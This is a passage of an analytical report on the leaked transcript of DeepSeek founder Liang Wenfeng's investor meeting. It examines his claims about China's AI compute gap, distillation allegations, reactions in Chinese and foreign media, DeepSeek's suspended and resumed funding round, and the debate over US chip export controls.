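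The first step has the least support. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind five DeepSeek papers had never studied or worked outside China. That shows China can train people who build very good models, but not that those who leave are a random sample. There is reason to doubt that they are, since researchers with the best offers find it easiest to go. Even a slight difference between those who leave and those who stay could matter if a few exceptional people have most of the important ideas.

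Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a company with a twentieth of the leader's compute has what the leader had about two years earlier. But Epoch also estimated that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of nearly three each year. If both companies have those methods, the expected lag in results falls to about 14 months.

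That is close to what Liang told the investors, so his figures for the time gap and the compute gap are fairly consistent. By the same calculation, a fifth of the leader's compute would mean a lag of seven to eight months, and a third would mean about five. His hope of a six-month lag with "a fraction" of American compute was therefore reasonable, but a three-month lag would require more than half of that compute or some other advantage.

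The measured lags, however, are shorter than 14 months, mostly three to ten. Either Chinese companies have more than a twentieth of the compute, or the benchmarks overstate their models' abilities, or something besides compute is helping them. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert found it "surprising" that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead given their advantage in compute. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag did grow from three months to four, but that is a small increase for such a large difference in spending.

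Compute is probably the largest cause of the gap, but Liang said it explained every difference he could see. His own answers about data and competition make that claim hard to accept.

### Data labelling

Liang said data was worth almost half of a model, and that improving AI at this stage came down to labelling. Labelling data means having people write or check the examples a model learns from, such as a correct solution to a programming problem or a judgment about which of two answers is better.

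Liang gave two reasons why China was behind. In The Low Down's translation, he first said that DeepSeek could not afford enough high-quality labelling, because experts cost as much in China as in the United States, so it started with the cheaper data. A few minutes later, an investor asked whether the new funding would help, and he answered that the bottleneck was time. American companies had started earlier, while Chinese ones had been doing it seriously for only about half a year. He said that more money or more cards would hardly speed this up, but he expected China to handle the problem fairly well within a year.

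Neither answer fits the claim that every difference comes from compute. Compute may have been the original cause, since American companies built strong models earlier and so learned earlier what data they needed. Liang hints at this when he mentions their larger supply of capital and cards. But even with 50,000 GB300s, a company would still have to find experts and organize their work.

Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, which also suggests that skilled people were scarce for at least this job. Liang thinks all talent shortages are temporary, so he could reply that this one is too.

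### Too many companies

Liang complained that China had too many model companies, partly because this left each with a smaller share of the country's chips and money, while the United States had perhaps three companies to supply.

This explanation is still about compute, but the cause is how it is divided among companies. If China had a fifth of America's compute and divided it among four times as many companies, each would have a twentieth as much as the average American company. Mergers could then close much of the gap between companies without any new chips, but they would also mean fewer independent attempts at a breakthrough. For example, a planner choosing three or four Chinese companies to receive all the chips in 2023 would probably not have picked DeepSeek.

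### Distillation

American companies offer distillation as another explanation for how Chinese companies stay so close. A developer distills a stronger model by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models to build competing ones.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 of those exchanges, or about 1%, to DeepSeek. DeepSeek has described a more innocent way of picking up a rival's output, writing in its Nature paper on R1 that the web pages it trained on contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

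The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are a small number for training a model from scratch. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would come to about a ten-thousandth of the text used to train V3. They could still matter in the last stage of training, when a small amount of excellent data has a large effect. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers, work that human labellers would otherwise do. If so, distillation could have eased the shortage of labelled data that Liang described to the investors, though he is not recorded as mentioning distillation.

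Distillation would help explain why the lag is shorter than expected from the difference in compute. It could also explain why a lag remains, since nobody can copy a model before getting access to it. But the evidence about DeepSeek's use of distillation comes mainly from competitors, and it does not show how much worse DeepSeek's models would have been without distillation.

### Other Chinese companies

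Liang's peers also blamed compute, but some were less confident about catching up. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) covers a January discussion among AI leaders from Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Zhipu, in which the estimated chance of China taking the lead was no more than 20%. Bloomberg reported that Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount to research. This supports Liang's point about experiments and suggests that gaining users can leave a company with less compute for research.

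Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, agreed that chips were a bottleneck but asked whether China had enough researchers willing to take risks on entirely new ideas. Liang's argument does not allow for a difference in researchers' willingness to take risks. DeepSeek might be a counterexample to Yao's worry, since it lets its staff spend half their time on whatever interests them.

Moonshot's case comes closest to testing Liang's theory. By Raschka's measure, it had the smallest lag of any open-weight developer in December, and it reportedly relied on Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost those chips entirely. A company that close to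 the frontier would presumably not slow down so much if talent and clever methods could easily replace compute.

If China's lag grows in 2027, it will be difficult to tell how much of the change is due to chips and how much to the loss of American models to learn from, because Chinese companies may lose access to both at once. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that in November Washington and the American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation together, and puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six months.

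## The reaction in China and the suspended funding round

Chinese readers learned from the transcript that DeepSeek's founder thought China was one to two years behind the United States in AI and that he was still buying Nvidia's chips. But much of the commentary that followed was about his character. DeepSeek's more immediate problem was the funding round, since it was days away from signing agreements with a second group of investors.

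### Sage Liang

Liang's online admirers call him *Liang sheng* (梁圣), or Sage Liang. The technology site 快科技, whose earlier headline described Huawei completely replacing Nvidia, used the name half-jokingly in a second article, *看完梁文锋的闭门会 我敢打赌DeepSeek不会涨价了* (2026) ("Having read Liang Wenfeng's closed-door meeting, I bet DeepSeek won't raise prices"). The article described people copying out his sayings like disciples. Feng Ji, who led development of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, had called the remarks stirring.

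Liang's admirers mostly praised his restraint. 数字力场's *梁文锋的8个“不”和1个“要”* (2026) ("Liang Wenfeng's eight 'nos' and one 'yes'"), a column by the commentator She Zongming, lists eight things he refuses to do. He won't present his staff as geniuses, maximize profit, close his models, fight for users or build the next super-app. He is also leaving video generation, 3D modelling and world models (systems that learn to simulate physical surroundings) to others. The one thing he wants is AGI. The column argues that his restraint is strategic, since giving up smaller gains improves his chances of achieving AGI.

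The column's main evidence is that High-Flyer spent a billion yuan on 10,000 Nvidia A100s when it could have used the money for trading. This is an odd example of restraint, because spending that much on AI chips before most people had heard of ChatGPT was a very large bet. The column partly concedes this when it praises Liang for concentrating his stake where it was most likely to pay off.

快科技 was more interested in how DeepSeek could afford its prices. A language model must reprocess the whole conversation each time the user adds to it, unless the company has saved the intermediate results, called a cache. Caches are large, and companies tend to hold them in expensive memory and delete them quickly. DeepSeek compresses its caches enough to keep them on ordinary disks. The site calculated that V4-Pro's cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 6 for a competitor. It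 reported that DeepSeek keeps caches for hours or days, while Anthropic keeps them for five minutes unless the customer pays more. It added that a popular model keeps its machines busy, which lowers the cost of each answer.

That explains DeepSeek's prices better than generosity does, and it fits Liang's reported claim that he makes a sixfold profit at those prices. But the site may have lost its bet. In September, Liang told investors that higher prices had not driven customers away, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Information. In May he had ruled out further price cuts, but that did not rule out increases.

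### How much of the discussion was about chips

For its 2026 article *梁文锋当不成赛博圣人* ("Liang Wenfeng can't be a cyber-saint"), the Chinese investment news outlet ChinaVenture used AI to count keywords in a 27,000-character version of the transcript.

| Subject of the words | Approximate count |
|---|---|
| Model technology | 221 |
| Liang's values, such as restraint, vision and open source | 123 |
| Chips and compute | 114 |
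| Commercialization | 109 |
| The investment, such as valuation, returns and shares | 15 |

By this count, chips came up almost as often as Liang's values, but the numbers are rough. ChinaVenture found only three uses of "profit" in the entire transcript, yet the passages that it and 数字力场 quote contain five. ChinaVenture also found 29 uses of "restraint", while 数字力场 counted five but quoted six. The two may have used different versions of the text, and an AI program may have miscounted.

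The commentary discussed chips less than the meeting had. None of the three articles mentions Liang's estimate of the American lead, or his remark that nearly all of DeepSeek's next machines would come from Nvidia. 数字力场 treats the shortage of compute as another reason for praise, saying that the more efficient company goes further when chips are limited. 快科技 says that DeepSeek has always been short of compute, but uses this to explain why its models are cheap.

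快科技 was more careful about software in this article than in its earlier headline about Huawei. It pointed out that a TileLang program still goes through CUDA when it runs on an Nvidia card. It took DeepSeek's interest in TileLang as a sign that the company is preparing to leave Nvidia, not that it has left.

Fan and Li noted that the state-owned outlet Yicai reported Liang's less flattering remarks, about both the dependence on Nvidia and the lag behind the United States. The subject was evidently not off limits. Many editors may have thought the chip shortage was too familiar in China to be news, unlike four hours of Liang speaking freely.

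All three commentaries, like iFeng Tech's digest, left out the sentence about noncompliant cards, perhaps for legal reasons or because it was brief and vague.

Some investors read the transcript as a stock tip. Late on 23 July, a user of the financial site Eastmoney posted on its forum for shareholders of Unisplendour, which sells servers and networking equipment. The user wrote that Nvidia's moat was crumbling and that Huawei's supernode could completely replace Nvidia's products, then asked whether the moment had come for the domestic supply chain. The post left out Liang's remark that Huawei could not make enough chips, which matters a great deal to anyone buying shares in Huawei's suppliers. One anonymous post is weak evidence of public opinion.

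### Saints and institutions

ChinaVenture's article was the most substantial criticism. It begins by arguing that people already discuss AGI in religious terms, so they will treat anyone who promises to share it with everybody as a prophet, whether he wants the role or not. According to the article, after R1 made DeepSeek famous, the public wanted an AI bodhisattva who did not care about money, and cast Liang in that role.

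ChinaVenture was suspicious of the leak itself. The first round was settled in mid-June, but the transcript appeared only in late July, when the summaries and the full text both spread overnight. ChinaVenture called this the making of a god, announced in advance. Its article was written on 23 July, before news of the suspension. The suspension makes a publicity campaign much less likely, because DeepSeek was about to sign up new investors and had little reason to release a text that would lead it to suspend the round.

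ChinaVenture was also bothered by Liang's silence about money. By its count, he and his investors used the word "financing" only twice in a meeting about financing. It declined to guess at his motives but thought he came across as saintly. The round still more than doubled his wealth, from $16.7 billion to $36 billion, and made him the richest founder of an AI model company, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Fan and Li.

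Most of ChinaVenture's argument is about control. It says that Liang's restraint is a calculation and that calculations change under pressure, so one man's character is a poor safeguard for a technology as powerful as AGI. It compares him with Demis Hassabis, who sold DeepMind to Google to get money and compute. Hassabis's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman insisted on writing an independent oversight board into the contract. The article says Liang has not even considered the question of independent oversight. It concludes that AGI needs an institution, although nobody yet knows what one would look like.

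The terms of DeepSeek's first round support this criticism, though ChinaVenture does not cite them. Nearly all the outside investors gave up their votes, so they could not stop Liang if he abandoned restraint. The DeepMind example gives weaker support, because by ChinaVenture's own account the written safeguard did not hold either. Liang could answer that DeepSeek publishes its models and that he cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. That limits his power over existing models, but he could still choose not to publish the next one.

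数字力场 was admiring but thought Liang had left two important questions open. One was whether a company with no performance targets and little overtime could stay that way after growing to thousands of people and going public. The other was what DeepSeek would do if continual learning did not lead to AGI, since it had left world models to its competitors. The column excused these gaps by citing Liang's confidence that he will succeed as long as the team stays together, though many equally confident founders have failed.

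Small shareholders have an older grievance against High-Flyer, Liang's quantitative fund. Individuals do much of the trading on China's stock exchanges, and many of them believe that quantitative funds profit at their expense by trading faster than any person can. The authorities have sometimes taken their side. In February 2024 the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges suspended Lingjun, another quantitative fund, from trading for three days after it sold about 2.6 billion yuan of shares within a minute. High-Flyer was not involved, but quantitative trading paid for DeepSeek. Investors who blame such funds for their losses have reason to be unimpressed by Liang's remark that it is wise to leave profits for others.

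### Huawei and the stock market

In September, two Huawei executives made several of Liang's points to journalists at the company's annual conference, though not in reply to him. 虎嗅网's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026) reports the remarks of Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, and Liao Heng, the chief scientist of its chip division.

| Subject | Liang, May | Huawei, September |
|---|---|---|
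| Supply | The one real problem, probably from 2026 to 2028 | Huawei sells every chip it makes. Supply may match demand worldwide around 2029, and later in China |
| Cards for a very large model | 200,000 Ascend 950s | Leading Chinese laboratories need clusters of about 200,000 cards |
| CUDA | Nvidia's advantage is disappearing quickly | New compiler languages are closing the gap, and leading laboratories care less about CUDA than two years ago |

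Huawei's agreement with Liang on software is weak support for him, because Huawei wants to sell chips and DeepSeek is its partner in the software work. Its agreement on supply is stronger evidence, because a company gains little by telling customers that they may have to wait until after 2029. That date is, if anything, more pessimistic than Liang's.

Xu also said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China in the sales that Huawei could count. Nvidia could sell very little there, which makes the lead less impressive than it sounds.

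The clearest movement in share prices came four months after the leak, when DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips. The next day, 2 December, a group of Ascend-related Chinese shares rose by more than 6%, and over ten of them reached the daily limit, according to Yicai's *昇腾产业链批量涨停，订单兑现待验证* (2026). DeepSeek had disclosed that each Ascend card could bring in about 118 yuan an hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. Traders circulated an estimate that a card would pay for itself in 5.4 months.

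That estimate looks optimistic. It assumes that the card is in use half the time, which would bring in about 43,000 yuan a month, or 233,000 yuan in 5.4 months. But Yicai also reports that bids to supply China Mobile with Ascend supernodes averaged about 570,000 yuan a card. At that price, the card would take about 13 months to earn back its cost, not counting electricity and maintenance. This is still a good return, and not far from Liang's ten-month rule.

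Yicai warned that some share prices had risen much faster than the companies' business. Shares in Teamsun (华胜天成) had doubled since the start of November, yet the company had bought less than 10 million yuan of AI servers from Huawei in the first three quarters of the year.

### The suspension

DeepSeek began talks on a second round weeks after closing the first. Jiang (2026), in *China's DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round*, reported on 15 July that the company wanted at least 10 billion yuan, at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026), published the same day, cited foreign reports that the final amount could be several times larger.

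After the transcript spread, Bloomberg reported on Friday 24 July that DeepSeek had verbally told some prospective investors that they would not be signing agreements in the coming days, although they had expected to. Bloomberg could not establish whether the company had told all of them, and its sources said DeepSeek might resume the deal later.

The same sources said the suspension stemmed "in part" from Liang's frustration over online reports about his comments. Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, writes that Liang himself told the investors to hold off. This is probably a mistake, because her article summarizes Bloomberg's, which reports only that the company told them.

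The words "in part" allow for other causes, and DeepSeek has not given its own account. 邹 (2026), in *DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元*, an article for the business magazine Caijing, describes one possible cause, a delayed model release. DeepSeek had planned to release the official version of V4 in mid-July, but it released only the smaller model, V4-Flash, on 31 July. V4-Pro was still not out when the article appeared on 5 August. An investor close to DeepSeek told Caijing in late July that the company was under considerable pressure in training its new model. A seller might reasonably wait for a good release before setting a price, especially as investors had just shown how much a release could affect demand. According to Caijing, people trying to resell places in Moonshot's funding round had found no buyers for days, but the places were suddenly in demand once Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model.

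But DeepSeek already knew about its delay when it arranged to sign, and it resumed the round before V4-Pro was ready, so the delay doesn't explain the timing very well.

DeepSeek may also have wanted to find out who had leaked the transcript before sharing more information. Some of the first-round investors were considering putting in more money, and one of them, or someone they had passed the file to, was an obvious suspect. This is only a guess, since no source has reported such an inquiry.

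A third possible explanation is a plan to ask for more money, but this was probably not why DeepSeek suspended the round. It returned seeking 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion, but it had been open to a larger sum from the start and could have raised its target without sending investors away.

The leak remains the best explanation for the suspension. It came just before the suspension and is the only cause that people with knowledge of the deal are reported to have given. The break was also short, at most twelve days between the two reports, which would be surprising if an investor had found something seriously wrong with the business.

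### The second round resumes

Caijing originally reported the restart. 华尔街见闻's *报道：DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元* reprints that report, so it is not independent confirmation. Caijing's sources said that DeepSeek planned to sign by late August and that everyone involved in the talks wanted to keep quiet this time. Several firms that had been seeking a place in the round thought it was still suspended.

DeepSeek had plenty of replacement investors. Investors had offered more than 100 billion yuan for the first round, about twice what the company took, and those it had turned away were waiting to invest. DeepSeek missed its August target but kept increasing the size of the new round. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) put it at 80 billion yuan or more on 8 October, and two weeks later China Daily, citing Reuters, put it at about 100 billion.

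| Date of report | Amount (billion yuan) | Valuation before the new money (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July, before the leak | at least 10 | at least 480 |
| 5 August | 50 | about 500 |
| 8 October | at least 80 | not given |
| 22 October | about 100 | not given |
| 20 November | about 105.5 | about 510 |

The last row combines press reports of the amount with company registration records. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported that a partnership set up for the round held 17.3% of DeepSeek, and gave a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan including the new money. Subtracting the reported investment of 105.5 billion yuan leaves a valuation of 510 billion before the round. The investment is 17.1% of 615.5 billion, close to the partnership's 17.3% stake. DeepSeek had not disclosed the amount.

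The leak did no visible harm to DeepSeek's standing with investors. The company raised about ten times the minimum it had sought in July, at a slightly higher price. Investors may have already known most of what was in the transcript, since those from the first round had heard the remarks in person. The chip shortage was also a fairly good reason to invest, because DeepSeek could use the money to buy chips.

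Tencent and funds backed by CATL were again the largest investors, each supplying about 9.6% of the round, or roughly 10 billion yuan. China Mobile and a company belonging to CITIC Securities each supplied about 7.7%. China Telecom, the phone maker Vivo, the appliance maker Midea and the carmaker Geely also joined.

China Mobile and China Telecom are state-owned and unlikely to put billions of yuan into a business whose founder has angered the government, so their participation is some evidence that the transcript did not anger officials. It does not show that officials liked what he said, since they could have disliked the leak and still wanted DeepSeek to have the money.

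ChinaVenture had predicted in July that the public would turn on "Sage Liang" as soon as DeepSeek raised prices, lost researchers or fell behind schedule. By September, DeepSeek had done all three to some extent. 金融界's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Xiaomi and others had hired away some of its researchers, even though the main purpose of the first funding round was to keep the team together. DeepSeek, which had about 300 employees, announced on 7 September that it would hire 150 more. Customers seem to have been forgiving. In remarks that month that also reached the press, Liang told investors that revenue was running at $1 billion a year, more than double the rate a few months earlier.

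### Plans for a stock-market listing

DeepSeek was already preparing to list its shares when the transcript leaked. According to foreign reports that 字母榜 cited in July, it was talking to accountants and banks, hoped to finish its financial statements by the end of December, and would apply in late 2026 or early 2027 to list in 2027.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange had made a listing easier on 17 June, one day after the first round closed. It issued guidance for AI companies that want to list on its STAR Market, a board for technology companies, under a standard that does not require a profit. An applicant must develop its own large models and have at least one in wide use. It must also show a clear technical advantage or lead a national AI project, and disclose how much people use its models and how they rank in tests. 字母榜 wrote that the rules could have been written for DeepSeek.

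In September DeepSeek hired CITIC Securities to prepare the listing, according to a Reuters report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). 金融界 adds that the company planned to start the formal process in 2026 but had not settled the date, size or price. CITIC also invested in the second round through an affiliate, so it stands to gain from the listing as a shareholder. In early December the timetable from July was still achievable.

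字母榜 also cited foreign reports that DeepSeek was developing its own AI chip to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. In May, Liang had reportedly told investors that he did not want to develop one. He may have changed his mind, or the project may have been small or exploratory. 字母榜 estimates that designing an advanced chip from scratch normally takes 18 to 24 months and costs 3 to 7 billion yuan, which DeepSeek could now afford.

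A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to stay silent about the subjects discussed in the transcript. Companies applying to the STAR Market normally publish a prospectus that describes their main suppliers, equipment and business risks, including foreign sanctions. They can ask to withhold commercial or state secrets, and Chinese chip companies have used this option to disguise suppliers' names. But DeepSeek would still have to tell the exchange where its computing power comes from, and its lawyers would have to decide whether all the cards were compliant.

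## The reaction abroad

When the transcript appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot had just released its Kimi K3 model, and the Trump administration was debating what to do about it. American policy writers therefore read Liang's remarks mainly as evidence about export controls. His remarks supported several conclusions, but he also said something that counted against each one.

| Conclusion | Remark in its favor | Remark against it |
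|---|---|---|
| Controls hold China back | Lack of compute explains the gap with the United States | Nearly all of DeepSeek's next machines come from Nvidia |
| Controls help Chinese chipmakers | Buyers have no choice, and the software problem will be gone within a year | Huawei probably cannot make enough cards before 2029 |
| Chips get past the controls | DeepSeek can buy "some noncompliant cards" | Nobody in China can buy Nvidia's cards |

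All three conclusions can be true at once, for reasons the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave in its 2025 paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The paper argued that controls would succeed only if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling and also kept Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia. It described both as exceedingly difficult and concluded that controls could at best slow China down. The disagreement is over how much controls slow China, and for how long.

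### Evidence that export controls work

Two days after the leak, Shakeel Hashim argued most directly that Liang's remarks supported export controls, in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. He contrasted the 200,000 Huawei chips that Liang said a frontier model would need with the 16,000 Huawei could supply him, and quoted Liang calling the shortage "currently basically unsolvable". Hashim preferred chip controls to sanctions on companies that distill American models, because nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation.

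Two of his details are slightly off. He gave Huawei's total capacity for 2026 as 750,000 chips, but that is Epoch's figure for the 950PR alone, and Epoch expects 1.5 million Ascend chips altogether. The 200,000 cards were Liang's estimate of what a model as large as the biggest American ones would need, not a number he said he had asked for, and he had no plans to build such a model yet. Neither correction makes the shortage much less severe.

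The argument is weaker on what caused the shortage. Liang blamed both the difficulty of buying chips and Chinese companies' smaller capital investment, but Hashim mentioned only the chips. DeepSeek had refused outside money for three years. Beijing also contributed to the shortage by urging companies to buy Chinese processors and cracking down on Nvidia's at customs.

Later events suggest that chips were nonetheless the tighter limit. By December, DeepSeek had raised about 150 billion yuan in two rounds. Jing Yang, Asia bureau chief of The Information, discussed how DeepSeek and Moonshot now had more money than compute to spend it on (Leong, 2026, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*). If capital had been the main obstacle, raising it should have solved more of the problem.

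Hashim's argument also depends on how soon AI becomes transformative. OpenAI planned to run an automated research "intern" in late 2026 on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total. Hashim wrote that a temporary American lead could become permanent if such systems begin improving themselves. A chip shortage that ends around 2029 matters much less if progress is slower.

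Supporters of export controls had already made the same case without the transcript. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) had argued that Huawei's weakness was "evidence that the controls are working". It estimated that selling China three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Because an H200 matches an H100 in arithmetic performance, those chips would also provide more than three times the computing power that Epoch estimated for Huawei's output that year.

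By April, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, was quoting a version of Liang's 2024 remark that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not funding. He added that the 750,000 950PR chips Huawei planned to make amounted to less than a week of American production, adjusted for quality. That agrees with Epoch's figures. A 950PR does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, so 750,000 of them equal about 375,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of about 440,000 H100s a week.

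In June, David Feith gave the Senate an even lower estimate of Huawei's output, from the Institute for Progress. The institute put it at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, against 6.89 million for the United States. Epoch's estimate for Huawei converts to about 350,000, more than twice the top of that range but only about 5% of the American figure. Feith also told senators that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, routinely admitted they were short of compute.

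The transcript added little to the basic argument beyond numbers from someone who buys the chips. Trivium China presented them as exposing a "compute bottleneck". Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's founder, made a broader case for the importance of compute in a late July podcast on the Council on Foreign Relations site, *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. He thought differences in data and methods between the US and China would even out, and put the rest of the world's advantage over China in chips at 10 or 12 to one. Liang's 20-to-one figure is not directly comparable, since he was comparing companies or models.

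### Whether controls speed up Huawei

Jensen Huang, the best-known advocate of the opposite view, made his case before the leak. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Huang warns DeepSeek running on Huawei chips would be ‘horrible’*, he feared that if DeepSeek proved a competitive model could run without Nvidia, other companies would follow and CUDA would gradually lose its dominance. A related argument appeared even earlier, in the week after R1 made DeepSeek famous, when Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be accelerating Chinese AI by forcing engineers to use their chips more efficiently.

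No prominent official, executive or think tank appears to have used the leaked remarks to argue that Huawei could replace Nvidia. The idea appeared mostly in headlines. TechNews (科技新報), a Taiwanese technology site, announced on 24 July that Huawei could break free of Nvidia within a year and that China trailed the United States only in compute. Liang's one-year forecast was about software, and better software would not give Huawei more chips to sell. Digital Citizen led with Huawei's systems replacing Nvidia's, though its article also covered the chip shortage.

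Liang gave this argument better support when he said that Chinese chips would struggle in a normal market but that buyers currently have no choice, because there he was describing cause and effect. DeepSeek's engineers were working on Huawei's software partly because they could not count on Nvidia's hardware, and their work makes it easier for the next company to switch. TechNews also covered this part of his talk, in a summary that mentions a historic window for domestic chips.

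American limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China create demand for Huawei's, but limits on memory and manufacturing equipment restrict how many Huawei can make. Liang's remarks suggest that the limits on Huawei's production would have the stronger effect until about 2029. Hashim accepted that controls hasten a Chinese substitute, but thought the years before it arrived were worth having.

It is also unclear how much Beijing would relax if Washington did. Beijing kept promoting domestic processors in 2025 even after Nvidia could sell the H20 again, so some of Huawei's progress would probably have happened without the controls. In November, as American officials questioned Nvidia about its compliance, Chinese experts said the pressure could speed up the shift to domestic chips, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026).

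Before the leak, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* described a dilemma for Nvidia's chief executive. If Chinese chips were already competitive, export controls were not depriving Nvidia of a huge market, but if Nvidia's chips were better, selling them to China would speed up Chinese AI. Liang's willingness to pay above the normal price for Nvidia cards fits the second possibility. Huang could answer that he was worried about Huawei's position in several years, and Liang's optimism about software gives that answer some support.

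When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April, it said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that Ascends were used for some of the training. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, from the newsletter Tech Buzz China, points out that "training" covers both the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, and cheaper later work such as fine-tuning. Huawei did not specify which stage used its chips. If they were used only for the later work, V4 is much weaker evidence that China can do without Nvidia.

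### The sentence about noncompliant cards

No legislator, official or company appears to have cited Liang's remark about buying noncompliant cards, though it might have been expected to cause the most trouble in Washington. The strongest claim based on the remark remains the one in the OECD's incident database. ChinaTalk quoted the sentence without accusing DeepSeek of breaking the law.

Hashim left out the ambiguous half-sentence, although it would have helped his case for stricter enforcement. He used Kimi K3 as his example of chips getting past the controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said that Moonshot had trained the model on Nvidia Blackwell chips that were either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. This allegation was more useful to Hashim because it was clearer, came from a named official and concerned a new and powerful model.

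American politicians also suspected DeepSeek independently of Liang's remarks. In March, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, named DeepSeek among companies that he said worked for the Chinese military. He wanted to keep all American AI chips out of China. Some China experts said in the same article, Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026), that large-scale smuggling would be unnecessary if China had comparable technology of its own.

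Their argument shows why smuggling is hard for either side to use as evidence, because it proves both that the controls are imperfect and that the chips are worth a good deal of trouble to obtain. Judging whether the controls are failing requires comparing the number of chips that get through with the number Chinese companies would otherwise buy. Liang's "some" gives neither number, but his difficulty in spending 20 billion yuan on cards suggests that whatever supply he had fell well short of what he wanted.

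### Liang as a reluctant national champion

Other foreign readers were more interested in Liang than in the controls. ChinaTalk's essay concludes that he has somewhat settled into the role of national champion without wanting to be "an out-and-proud part of China, Inc." Liang spoke of a "historic mission" when discussing overcoming the hardware restrictions, and said DeepSeek's main reason for buying from Huawei was to support a domestic ecosystem.

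He also had ordinary business reasons for the purchase. A company that relies on one foreign supplier, whose government could block sales, benefits from making a second supplier usable. DeepSeek also gets early experience with chips that its larger Chinese rivals are competing for. Either patriotism or self-interest could explain the purchase, so it doesn't reveal much about which one mattered to him.

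ChinaTalk was skeptical of Liang's remark that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. It read the remark as reassurance that he would manage investors' money carefully, rather than as a description of his relationship with the state. That seems right, since state investors joined both funding rounds, although their investment in a successful company does not show that Beijing would rescue a failing one.

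Liang said nothing about the dangers of AGI, and ChinaTalk suggested that he might worry less than others about the consequences of a race. The call is weak evidence of his views on safety, since the questions came from people interested in returns, but he also spoke for two and a half hours on subjects of his own choosing. Schneider said on the podcast that China's leaders still regard AI as a normal technology with a lot of growth ahead. That view less easily explains Liang's silence, because he expects models to develop their own successors.

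Feng (2026), writing in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, focused on Liang's philosophy of restraint. She thought it resonated in a culture that values humility and long-term ambition over quick profits. She also described DeepSeek's strategy as "low-margin pricing". DeepSeek's prices are lower than its rivals', but the sixfold profit Liang claimed would mean its margins are very high. Fred Gao, in his introduction, which OODA Loop reprinted, compared Liang's understanding of AI to Daoist philosophy.

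Liang told investors that DeepSeek's sales to businesses could reach several hundred million dollars a year, though he did not want commercial goals to direct the research. ChinaTalk's August essay adds that he thought the company could soon make a net profit. Schneider summarized Liang's attitude to business as "products are for losers", according to the transcript in StationLM's *Jordan Schneider Thinks the Real AI Race Is About Compute, Not Models* (2026). His host, Sebastian Mallaby, wrongly understood DeepSeek to be telling investors that it would make essentially no revenue.

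Foreign and Chinese coverage overlapped in places. Feng emphasized restraint, much as the mainland columns about Sage Liang did. TechNews's headline resembled the 快科技 headline about Huawei completely replacing Nvidia. Yicai Global, a mainland outlet, gave foreign readers the same main point as Trivium in its English-language article *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Stanciuc opened with DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia and China's lag, which the Chinese commentaries had mostly left out. The clearest difference is that Hashim asked what the United States should do next, a question Chinese commentators had little reason to answer.

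### What Liang had to gain

Liang was raising money largely to buy chips, so he had a reason to exaggerate how much chips matter. Fortune reported in July that DeepSeek wanted more funds for an expansion plan that included more computing capacity. This incentive is a reason to give less weight to his claim that compute explains every difference between China and the United States.
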